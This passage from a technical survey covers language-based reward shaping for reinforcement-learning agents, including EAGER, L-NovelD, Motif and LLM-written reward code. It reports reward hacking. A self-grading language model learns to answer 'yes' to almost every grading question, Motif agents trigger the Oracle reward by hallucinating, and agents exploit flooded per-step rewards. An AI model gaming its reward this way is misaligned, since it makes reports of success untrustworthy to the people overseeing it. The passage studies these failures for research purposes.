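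To prevent this, Carta and colleagues paired some trajectories with questions from a different goal and made "no answer" the correct response. In one example, the agent takes the red box to the blue ball, and the question is "take the red ___ next to the blue key". The word "box" would be wrong because the agent never took the box to the key. Pairs like this force the network to check the whole sentence against the trajectory. They are also the most useful, so the team kept about 42% of the mismatched questions whose goals shared four words with the real one, but only about 10% of those whose goals shared none.

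They then checked a hundred trajectories in which the network could have worked out the answer without regard to the agent's behaviour. They found no case where it gave the correct word right at the start. Lucky answers later in an episode are harder to rule out. On "put next to" goals, they counted how many attempts the network needed once it had stopped returning "no answer":

| Missing word | Average number of attempts |
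|---|---|
| First colour | 4.37 |
| First object | 2.55 |
| Second colour | 1.69 |
| Second object | 1.25 |

Random guessing among six colours would take an average of 3.5 attempts without repeats and 6 with them, so the result for the first colour is not clearly better than chance. Carta and colleagues attribute this weak result to the short trajectories early in an episode, which give the network little information. Some of the wrong answers may also have been reasonable. If the agent goes to a green ball before the red one, "green" is a fair answer at that point.

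In the one-room "put next to" task, agents learned more slowly without the "no answer" option, and also when every correct answer received the same bonus regardless of confidence. Carta and colleagues weight the bonus by confidence because they expect roundabout trajectories to be harder to interpret and so to receive less. The weighting also reduces the bonus for lucky guesses. If the network spreads its probability almost evenly over six colours, a correct guess receives only about a sixth of the full bonus.

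### Four tasks

Carta and colleagues compared EAGER with ELLA, RIDE and plain PPO on four BabyAI tasks: PutNext in one room, PutNext in two rooms, Unlock and Sequence. They trained four agents per method on each task. EAGER did better than ELLA on both PutNext tasks and on Unlock, and eventually on Sequence. It beat RIDE clearly on PutNext and Sequence, and slightly on Unlock.

EAGER's larger bonuses may explain part of its lead over ELLA. In one-room PutNext, an EAGER agent could receive up to 9.6 for its four answers. ELLA's published settings give 0.25 or 0.5 per subtask, so an ELLA agent would receive at most 1 for going to both objects. Mirchandani and colleagues note that small bonuses are safer but may help less. Carta and colleagues don't report a comparison with bonuses of equal size.

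The result on Unlock is puzzling. "Open the green door" produces only two questions, one about the colour and one about the door, and neither is about the key the agent has to find first. If the network answers correctly only when the door opens, the bonuses arrive with the task reward, so they are useless. ELLA, by contrast, rewards the agent for picking up keys. The network's training data also didn't include locked doors. The network may have answered "green" when the agent picked up the green key or walked up to the door, but Carta and colleagues don't report which actions earned the bonuses.

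The difference on Unlock was also small, with a final average reward of 0.8903 for EAGER and 0.8765 for ELLA. If both agents always succeeded, EAGER's took about 15.6 steps and ELLA's about 17.6. Carta and colleagues report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ for this difference, but with the averages and spreads they give, four runs per method would produce a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 5% threshold. They probably treated many measurements from the same runs as independent.

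### A slow start on Sequence

On Sequence, ELLA was ahead for the first 150 million steps. EAGER then overtook it, but from about 350 to 650 million steps the two agents completed almost the same goals. EAGER's agent improved substantially on goals with a "put next to" instruction only after that, and ELLA's agent improved on them much more slowly.

Carta and colleagues attribute the slow start to the network's training on complete, successful trajectories. Early attempts at a Sequence goal are noisy and cover more than one room, so the network returns "no answer" too often and the agent gets few bonuses. Another possible reason is that λ was only 0.23 on this task, about a tenth of its value in one-room PutNext. This low value made Sequence the only one of the four tasks where EAGER's bonuses were no larger than ELLA's usual ones. It is also the only one where Carta and colleagues describe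 EAGER as starting behind.

Like ELLA, EAGER doesn't enforce the order of the steps. If the goal is "put the blue key next to the red box before you open the grey door", an agent that opens the door first can still earn bonuses for it. In principle, the network could detect the mistake, since it receives the word "before" and the agent's whole history. But its mismatched training questions come from other recent goals, which would rarely differ from the real one only in the order of their steps. The agent therefore has to learn the order mainly from the task reward.

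### How accurate the answers need to be

Carta and colleagues tested how much EAGER depends on its question-answering network by saving the network at several points during its training and using each version to train agents in one-room PutNext. Agents trained with versions that answered more than 56% of test questions correctly had nearly the same learning curves. At the start of the agents' training, the less accurate versions gave more correct answers, though often by chance, while the more accurate ones mostly returned "no answer". Agents trained with the more accurate versions still learned faster, because their bonuses depended on what they had done.

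ELLA was less tolerant of errors. When Mirchandani and colleagues trained its termination classifier on only 100 examples, the classifier was right 66% of the time, and the agent failed to learn properly. That percentage isn't directly comparable with EAGER's, because the two networks have different choices to make. ELLA's classifier chooses between yes and no, so guessing would be right half the time, while EAGER's network chooses among colours, objects and "no answer". A wrong "yes" from ELLA's classifier can also give the agent a reward it hasn't earned, whereas a wrong word from EAGER's network gives no reward.

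The 56% threshold comes from the easiest of the four tasks and may not apply to the others. In a separate test on Sequence, the network answered 74% of questions correctly for goals it had trained on and 67% for new ones, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar sentences.

### What each method needs in advance

Carta and colleagues present EAGER as needing less expert knowledge than ELLA:

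| Method | Examples | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | None | None |
| EAGER | 7,500 noisy trajectories per task | Which words are nouns or adjectives |
| ELLA | 15,000 trajectories | The family of subtasks and the size of the bonus |

EAGER removes the choice of subtasks, but its data requirements are not clearly lighter than ELLA's. ELLA's 15,000 episodes are of short tasks, such as going to a red ball, and its classifier uses only the last observation and one random observation from each. Mirchandani and colleagues also found that 2,000 examples worked just as well in the one environment where they tested this, though 500 did not. EAGER uses 30,000 trajectories over its four kinds of goal. Each PutNext or Sequence trajectory is a complete solution to the kind of task the agent is supposed to learn, so a person or program must already be able to do that task. EAGER's λ also depends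 on an estimate of how many steps a trained agent will need.

Carta and colleagues also trained an agent to imitate the many available solutions on one-room PutNext. It moved around the right objects but failed at every goal. Earlier BabyAI experiments had needed at least 244,000 demonstrations for the same task. A second method, which learns from recorded rewards without further practice, also failed. Recognising a solution evidently takes far fewer examples than producing one. Carta and colleagues conclude that the data couldn't give an agent a head start, but they don't report using PPO to train the imitating agent further. An agent that already goes to the right objects might have found the task reward much sooner than one that acts at random.

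### Questions as rewards for other systems

EAGER's network had to learn BabyAI's small vocabulary from training trajectories. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) started with Flamingo, a large pretrained model, and trained it on human judgments to answer questions about whether an agent had succeeded. In a simulated household and with a real robot arm, the resulting model worked better than purpose-built reward models when the wording or the scene was new.

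Researchers have also used questions drawn from instructions to train language models. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turns each instruction into a list of yes/no questions, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?", and a larger model grades responses against them. Training on these grades improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, by 6 points on one. The questions worked better when the model that wrote them was also given responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. Listing possible failures in a similar way might help EAGER with a goal like "open the green door", which doesn't mention the key.

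*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to the fraction of a prompt's requirements that the response meets. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three gets 2/3. Averaging several judgments makes the reward less noisy, provided their errors are not strongly correlated, but it also rewards incomplete responses. With a separate grader, this reward raised scores on an instruction-following benchmark by up to 11.1 points. When the model graded its own responses without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, apparently because it had learned to answer "yes" to almost every grading question. EAGER's agent cannot raise its reward this way, because the network that answers the questions is separate from the policy and finishes training before the agent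 starts.

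## L-AMIGo and L-NovelD: novelty measured in descriptions

The systems described so far reward behaviour that fits an instruction. Many games also produce text that describes the player's situation, such as "you see here a wand" when the player walks over one. A novelty bonus can use this text by rewarding the agent for reaching a situation whose description it hasn't seen before. The agent then needs no instruction, and nobody has to decide beforehand which descriptions matter.

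### Many screens, one discovery

Most novelty bonuses compare states, and two pictures of the same thing can differ in every pixel. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 1/√n the nth time it sees a state, and it looks at a bed from 100 angles. Each angle gives a new picture, so the agent earns 1 each time, or 100 in total. If the bonus counts descriptions instead, all 100 views are "a bed", and the agent earns about 18.6 in total. The bonus falls to 0.1 by the 100th view, so the agent soon does better by going elsewhere.

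*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) discusses an extreme case, a television showing random static. No two frames match, so an agent rewarded for new images may stay in front of it forever. A person would probably describe every frame as "a TV with no signal".

### NovelD and L-NovelD

Mu, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* by adding descriptions to two strong exploration methods that don't use language. One of them, NovelD, rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state s to a less familiar state s':

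F_state = max(N(s') − αN(s), 0) · first(s').

N is the novelty of a state, α is a weight (1 or 0.5 in these experiments), and first(s') is 1 on the agent's first visit to s' in an episode and 0 otherwise.

NovelD measures novelty with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent meets. Its error is small for familiar kinds of state and large for unfamiliar ones, so NovelD uses that error as N.

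*BeBold* (2020) applies the same rule with visit counts, giving a state visited n times a novelty of 1/n. A step from a state visited 100 times to one visited twice gives a reward of 1/2 − 1/100 = 0.49, while a step between two equally familiar states gives none. This concentrates the reward at the edge of what the agent has explored.

This resembles potential-based shaping with novelty as the potential, except that the maximum removes the penalty for moving back. The factor first(s') therefore has to prevent repeated bonuses, as ELLA's once-per-episode rule does. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues found that NovelD failed to learn when they removed this factor (*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, 2022).

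L-NovelD adds a second term of the same form for the descriptions ℓ and ℓ' of the two states:

F_text = max(N(ℓ') − αN(ℓ), 0) · first(ℓ'),

F = F_state + λF_text.

A separate pair of networks measures the novelty of the descriptions, and λ sets their weight in the reward. Suppose that α and λ are 1 and the agent picks up a key for the first time in an episode. If the novelty of the description rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the second term gives the agent a reward of 0.5.

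To check for first visits, Mu and colleagues' version of NovelD identifies a state by the agent's position. Picking up a key or using a wand doesn't move the agent to a new square, so these actions earn no direct reward from the first term, the original NovelD reward.

### AMIGo and L-AMIGo

The other method, AMIGo, trains a *teacher* network that sets goals for the agent, called the *student*. In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) defined a goal as a grid square that the student has to reach or change. The student gets a reward of 1 for doing so.

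The teacher's reward depends on how hard the goal was. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher gets 0.7 if the student takes at least a certain number of steps to reach the goal, and −0.3 if the student reaches it sooner or fails. In the grid worlds, this threshold starts at 7 steps and rises by one, to a maximum of 100, each time the student meets it ten times in a row. The teacher therefore has to keep finding goals that are difficult but possible.

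In L-AMIGo, the goals are descriptions, such as "open the red door". The teacher starts with an empty list and adds each description the first time the student triggers it. Some rooms have no red door, so another network estimates which goals are possible from the starting state. As the threshold rises, the teacher stops earning rewards for goals that have become easy, which has an effect similar to measuring novelty directly.

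The goals also make the training easy to follow. In one task, where the agent has to fetch a ball from a locked room, the teacher first proposed opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the ball.

### Results on 13 tasks

Mu and colleagues used six tasks from MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds on which BabyAI is built, and seven from MiniHack, a set of small levels based on the dungeon game NetHack. In the MiniGrid tasks, the agent must pick up a ball behind a locked door, and the key may be in another room or inside a box. The descriptions come from BabyAI's grammar in MiniGrid and from the game's own messages in MiniHack.

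Wand of Death is one of the harder MiniHack tasks. The agent must find a wand, pick it up, choose to zap something, select the wand and aim it at a minotaur that is chasing the agent. Agents encounter about 60 different messages in this task and typically need seven of them. Many of the others are useless, such as "that is a silly thing to zap".

All the agents learned with IMPALA, an algorithm that, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Each method had five runs per task. The table gives the final task reward, averaged over the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of extreme ones. A perfect score is about 1.

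| Tasks | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MiniHack | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| All 13 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| MiniGrid, descriptions also an input | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| All 13, with these MiniGrid runs | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Over all 13 tasks, descriptions raised the final reward by 47% for AMIGo and 85% for NovelD. These gains come largely from tasks where the original method failed. In the hard version of Wand of Death, both original methods scored 0, while L-AMIGo scored 0.85 and L-NovelD 0.75. But the runs varied a lot, and the 95% confidence interval for L-AMIGo is 0 to 0.90. In the hardest task, a chain of four rooms with lava for walls, no method scored above 0.01.

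Mu and colleagues report that descriptions helped more in larger environments, because the number of states grows while the number of descriptions stays about the same. The NovelD results fit this pattern. In the smallest of three similar key-and-door tasks, NovelD scored 0.88, almost as much as L-NovelD, but in the largest it scored 0 and L-NovelD scored 0.88. The AMIGo results fit less well, since AMIGo scored 0.92 in the largest task without descriptions.

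### Descriptions as an input

In MiniHack, every agent received the game's messages as an input, whether or not its reward used language. The MiniGrid agents had not received the language descriptions as an input, so Mu and colleagues reran those tasks with the descriptions given to every method. Over all 13 tasks, L-AMIGo still outperformed AMIGo by 23%, and L-NovelD outperformed NovelD by 46%.

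Those totals include the MiniHack results, which are the same as before. In MiniGrid alone, L-AMIGo's lead in final reward shrank from 0.26 to 0.02, although it still learned faster or more reliably on some tasks. L-NovelD's lead shrank from 0.38 to 0.15, and nearly all of that comes from the largest key-and-door task, where it scored 0.89 and NovelD 0.01. On the other five tasks the two were within 0.02 of each other. (The paper's text also lists the middle-sized key-and-door task as one that NovelD could not learn, but its table gives NovelD 0.89 there.)

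In MiniGrid, an agent with a good exploration method gained most of the benefit just from having the descriptions as input. The descriptions alone weren't enough, since plain IMPALA nearly solved the smallest task but failed on the harder ones. MiniHack provides better evidence for the reward itself, because all the agents there had the same text.

L-NovelD also needs both its terms. With the description term alone, it did worse in MiniGrid and MiniHack. Mu and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a simpler bonus for moving around, which can lead it to places where descriptions appear.

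### Meaning or grouping

Descriptions could help because the networks learn from the words, or only because the descriptions sort a huge number of states into a few groups. To separate these explanations, Mu and colleagues replaced each description with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. This kept the groups the same but removed the information that the two descriptions share most of their words.

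L-NovelD did about as well with numbers as with words, but L-AMIGo did significantly better with words, by 0.20 or 32%. Mu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of language is the grouping, but judging by their figures, this doesn't seem true of L-AMIGo. If 0.20 is a 32% improvement, the version with numbers scored roughly 0.63, not far above AMIGo's 0.57, so about three quarters of L-AMIGo's gain over AMIGo depended on the words.

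The difference between the two methods makes sense because L-NovelD only has to recognise unfamiliar descriptions, whereas L-AMIGo's student has to carry out the goal. What the student has learned about going to the yellow door can help it go to the red one.

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, give further evidence that a novelty bonus doesn't need to use the meaning of the words. Their bonus depended only on how often each exact message had appeared during training. In a MiniHack task with a new map in every episode, an agent trained with this bonus scored 0.99, while one trained with the same bonus based on its coordinates scored 0. The message "The door opens!" is a sign of progress on every map, but a position that is useful on one map may be a dead end on the next.

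The numbers and the counts both keep the groups that people created when they wrote the messages, so neither test shows whether those groups have to be meaningful. Tam and colleagues tested this in Playroom, a simulated 3D house where the agent has to lift an object, put it somewhere or find it. The simulator captions each view with text such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed." The policy never receives the captions, so they can only help through the reward.

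In one version, a network learns to caption the agent's views, and the agent gets a larger reward when the network gives the correct caption a low probability. For comparison, Tam and colleagues used a random network to assign the same captions to views. Each caption remained about as common, but it now covered views with similar random features instead of views with the same contents.

The agent with shuffled captions learned to lift objects faster than one with an image-based novelty bonus, so even arbitrary groups helped on the easiest task. It failed to learn the other two tasks, which the agent with correct captions learned. A novelty bonus can use numbers instead of words, but the groups have to reflect differences that matter for the task.

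Language is only one source of such groups. In Henaff and colleagues' 2022 experiments on 16 MiniHack tasks, a version of NovelD that counted messages for its once-per-episode rule did very well on tasks that involved using objects but poorly on navigation tasks. A version that counted positions showed the opposite pattern. Their method, E3B, did better overall than either. It learns which features of a state help to predict the agent's action, and rewards states whose features are unusual for the episode. E3B received the messages as part of the state, but nobody had to select them by hand.

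### Descriptions outside games

The game or simulator produces the descriptions in Mu and colleagues' experiments, so they are always true and freely available. They still needed some cleaning. In MiniHack, the researchers replaced all numbers with a single symbol, removed invented names and kept at most 100 messages per task. L-AMIGo cannot handle the full game of NetHack, where the number of messages is unlimited and many mean the same thing.

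In *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem by using single words from the messages as goals. They discard words the agent has never encountered or cannot reach. They also discard words it cannot control, which it encounters about as often when trying to avoid them as when seeking them.

A robot in a real kitchen gets no messages from its environment, so Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, suggest using object detectors or captioning models instead. Like ELLA's termination classifier, these need training data. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), the captioning model learned from the trajectories of already trained agents. Captioning mistakes may also be especially harmful to a novelty bonus, because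 wrong captions are often rare, and rare captions receive the largest bonus.

Tam and colleagues avoided captions altogether by using image networks that had trained on photographs with captions, such as CLIP. These networks give similar numbers to images that people describe in similar ways. The agent's bonus depends on how far its current view is from earlier ones in the same episode, measured in these numbers. In Playroom, this worked about as well as the simulator's captions. In a simulated city, where the agent only had to explore, dropping the captions had a clear cost:

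| Basis of the novelty bonus | Squares visited, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 60 |
| Image features learned during training | 83 |
| Image features trained to classify objects | 111 |
| Image features trained on captioned photographs | 153–162 |
| The simulator's captions | 225–241 |
| The agent's exact position | 346–539 |

Without the captions, the agent covered about a third less ground, though still roughly twice as much as with features learned during training. The image networks are far larger than the policy and add a lot of computation, so Tam and colleagues ran them only on every eighth step. They also expect the networks to work best on realistic images, which rules out games like Montezuma's Revenge for now.

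More recent systems get the novelty signal from the agent's own model. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), a vision-language model predicts what will appear next, and the agent gets a bonus when the next image doesn't match the prediction. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) uses a robot's control model to measure how new a scene is. On tasks that the robot mostly could not do at first, a run with this bonus solved 75 and a run without it solved 66.

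Even with better descriptions, rewarding novelty can lead an agent to seek out new things that are useless. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging the furniture, since every arrangement has its own description. A television with a working signal could also trap the agent, because its captions would keep changing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a similar result for a small example with a count-based bonus, in which the agent can either inspect something or keep a display producing new labels. If the bonus is summed over 64 or more steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection.

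## Language models and vision-language models as the source of shaping rewards

The NetHack messages "The door opens." and "It's solid stone." earn the same novelty bonus the first time they appear, even though an open door lets the player go somewhere new and the other message only means that the player has bumped into a wall. A large language model can tell which message is more favorable without examples from the game, because it learned about NetHack from its training text.

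Earlier systems needed people or hand-written programs to supply this kind of knowledge, usually as descriptions or labelled examples. A pretrained model can replace most of this work by judging events in the game, by writing the reward function as code, or by estimating how close the agent is to its goal. (Rewards based on the similarity between an image and a sentence don't need labels either, but Müller and Kudenko describe them as very noisy.)

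### Judging messages in NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of NetHack messages and turned its choices into a reward. These messages appear on about 10 to 20% of the game's screens. To collect them, they trained ten agents to maximize the game's score for a billion steps each and saved 100 episodes every 100 million steps. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens from these episodes.

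For each pair, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received the two messages but no picture of the game. The prompt contained instructions to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the one more likely to show progress, or neither. It also included a hint to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

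The model's choices were sensible overall, but its reasoning was sometimes wrong. In one published example, it chose a message that mentioned a staircase and an orc's helmet over one about solid stone. Its explanation was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, but the message described a staircase going up.

Klissarov and colleagues next trained a small network to give each message a score r, so that the agent could learn without further calls to the language model. The network treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the language model's choice:

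P(message 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If r₁ is 2 points higher than r₂, for example, the predicted probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When the language model chose neither message, training moves the prediction towards 50%.

The shaping reward for a message m is

F = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise,

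where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh. However often a message repeats, its total reward in an episode stays below about 1.2 times the first payment. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons that they had no action for using.

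### What the judged messages added

The agents learned with PPO, using F alone or together with the task reward. On the standard task of maximising the game's score, agents trained only on F scored higher than agents trained only on the score. Agents trained on both scored higher still.

One likely reason is that F rewards useful actions early. For example, opening a door earns a reward before the agent has found anything behind it. Agents trained on F also survived longer and killed more monsters than agents trained on the score, which hurried to deeper levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous.

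Agents trained on the score killed the pet that accompanies them in 99% of games, because this raises the score, while agents trained on F did so in 33%. Klissarov and colleagues see this as a sign that F reflects human intuition. But F sets low values to zero, so it does not penalise agents for attacking their pet. The simpler explanation is that agents trained on F had less to gain from killing it.

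The other tasks had sparse rewards, given only for reaching a certain dungeon level or finding a character called the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues compared F with Random Network Distillation (RND), whose bonus is the same prediction error that NovelD uses to measure novelty. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, agents with F learned faster but agents with RND finished with a higher success rate. On the tasks of reaching the third and fourth levels, PPO alone and PPO with RND never succeeded, while agents with F made substantial progress.

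NovelD and E3B did no better than RND overall, even though the researchers tuned the size of each bonus. Giving every message the same reward, which removes the language model's judgments, was not competitive either. Since the messages were the same, the improvement must have come largely from judging which ones mattered.

The quality of the judgments depended on the language model, and the agent reached the third level more often as the model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt also gave people some control over how the agent played. Compared with a prompt without hints, asking for gold increased the amount the agent collected by 106%, asking for combat increased its kills by 150%, and asking for descent into the dungeon increased its descents by only 17%.

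The learning curves of the later agents leave out the training that produced the recordings. The ten agents that made them practised for 10 billion steps in total, with the game's score as their reward. The recordings don't have to show skilled play, however. Performance barely fell when Klissarov and colleagues removed every episode with a score above 700 and kept only about 100,000 pairs, but it collapsed when they kept only a few tens of thousands of pairs.

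*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) has the language model judge messages during the agent's own training. The model labels each message individually as either extremely helpful or not. This can take far fewer queries than comparing messages in pairs, since 1,000 different messages need 1,000 labels but form 499,500 pairs. However, a two-way label cannot rank one helpful message above another.

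### Hallucinating the goal

Without human demonstrations, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task of finding the Oracle. Motif's agents earned the task's reward in about 30% of episodes, but they had found a way to trigger it without going to the Oracle. They almost never left the first level of the dungeon, and the Oracle is below the fifth.

An agent using this trick survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It kills the mould and eats the corpse, which makes other monsters appear on the screen as random characters. It then stays near a monster without attacking, even if the monster attacks first. If the monster happens to appear as the Oracle, the environment's code registers that the agent has found the Oracle and gives the agent the task reward.

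The agent is rewarded by mistake because the task reward's code checks only what the nearby character looks like. Agents trained on the task reward alone never discovered this loophole. With Motif's shaping reward, the agent learned to survive and fight, which gave it time to find the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unacceptable behaviour when combined.

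They then changed the task so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards still found the real Oracle, though less often. So Motif made progress on the intended task, but the 30% figure overstates how much.

Rewording the prompt had a similar effect. Although the new prompt asked for nearly the same judgments and the loophole was still open, agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference to the game's score. A sparse task can evidently amplify small changes in the shaping reward, because the agent goes on to practise whichever route first leads to success.

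### Writing the reward as code

Motif calls its language model hundreds of thousands of times. If the model instead writes the reward function as a program, one call may be enough, because the program runs at every step without the model. ARM-FM used GPT-4o to write such programs, but a person had to correct some of them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model could make such corrections itself.

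The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The model receives a description of the task and of the information available at each step, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It then writes a Python function that returns the shaped reward. The function can store information during an episode, so it can give the bonus for picking up a key only once. The system checks that the code runs before using it.

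In the one-shot version, a PPO agent trains with this function for 3,000 episodes. In the refined version, a fresh agent first trains for 500 episodes as a trial. The system sends the language model the old code, the success rate, the average reward and a diagnosis, and asks for a better function. After up to three trials, a new agent trains for the full 3,000 episodes.

Wang and colleagues used nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, usually with ten runs per method. These are the success rates over the last 100 episodes for six of the MiniGrid tasks:

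| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Written by a person | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |

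The generated rewards helped most in tasks with clear intermediate events, such as picking up a key or opening a door. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mainly has to walk to a goal, every kind of added reward lowered the average success rate. Without an obvious event to reward, a bonus may draw the agent away from the goal. On two harder tasks, no method succeeded in even 1% of episodes.

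RND did not beat plain PPO on any of the nine MiniGrid tasks, but its bonus had a fixed size in the main comparison. When Wang and colleagues tried three sizes on the small DoorKey task, the smallest raised success to 100%, compared with about 15% for the size used in the main comparison. On the larger DoorKey task, none of the three got above 1%, and adding RND to the one-shot reward reduced success from 58.3% to 0.1%.

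### How the generated rewards failed

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the first versions of the code. One is *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as the largest possible task reward. The agent walked in circles, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rider, and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

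The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment. In MiniGrid, for example, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some functions treated the action numbers as compass directions. A third fault, bonuses too small to matter, was rarer.

The automatic diagnosis uses simple rules. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system warns the model about possible flooding. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. A third rule, for agents that have stopped improving, requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never apply in these 500-episode trials.

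In one run on DoorKey, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore gave as much reward as opening the door, and the trial agent succeeded 29% of the time. The next version removed the per-step reward and rewarded reaching new parts of the room, which raised success to 67%. A further revision reached 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still too long, and the fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time.

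### How much the diagnosis helped

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback to find out what caused the improvement. When the language model received only the success rate and average reward, success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without saying which had occurred, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap between this list and the full diagnosis was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice that the model could have received before writing its first function.

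A second experiment gave it that advice from the start, together with a complete description of the environment's actions and data. The table shows success with the first function and after refinement:

| Language model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

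None of the six changes was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku, the better prompt alone raised one-shot success by about 21 points on each task. The stronger models often wrote a good function on the first attempt, which left less to fix through refinement.

The 86.7% success rate on KeyCorridor was also probably lucky, because the average ranged from 35% to 71% in five smaller repetitions of the standard procedure, with three to five runs each. The diagnosis sometimes did harm. In one three-run test, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the flooding warning, which suggests that the warning had led the model to rewrite functions that already worked.

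A simpler method is to generate several shaping functions and keep the best. Wang and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey-8×8 with every combination of five functions and five random seeds, and estimated that the choice of function explained 96% of the variation in success. Most functions either clearly worked or clearly failed. If 58% of them work, the chance that at least one of three works is about 93%. When the researchers generated three functions, tested each briefly and trained with the best, the success rate was 92.3%.

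The approach worked less well when the environment already gave frequent rewards. Two simulated tasks, running and hopping, have no final goal, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The system therefore reported flooding after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule based on success rate with one based on whether the return was rising, but the refined rewards still gave no reliable improvement. In the hopping task, 600 extra episodes without shaping raised the average return from 453 to 882, while the average return with the refined reward reached only 472.

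### Learning a potential from pairs of images

Reward code needs access to facts such as the agent's position and the object it carries. Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, uses camera images instead. A vision-language model compares two images and chooses the one closer to the goal, much as Llama 2 compared messages for Motif. The resulting score serves as a potential.

The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without any shaping. Every 4,000 steps after that, the system picks 20 random pairs of the images collected so far. The vision-language model receives each pair with a short goal, such as "Open a drawer." It describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then chooses the first image, the second or neither. This takes about 5,000 queries over a million steps.

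A smaller network learns a score r(s) from these choices, using the same formula as Motif. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 · 1 / (1 + exp(−r(s))),

and 0 in a state that ends the episode. If r rises from 0 to 1, the potential rises from 0.45 to about 0.66, and with γ = 0.99 the agent earns a shaping reward of about 0.20. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. Even if reaching the goal ends the episode and the potential falls to 0, the agent still gains at least 0.1 on that step.

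The experiments used SAC, which, unlike PPO, stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Whenever the potential changes, the system recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored steps. Both vision-language models were small enough to run on a single GPU. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, evaluated images from four Meta-World tasks, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, evaluated images from three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects.

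With five runs per method, the shaped agents learned faster on average than unshaped ones on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on two. In the button-pressing task, they did better than agents trained with Meta-World's hand-designed dense reward. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable.

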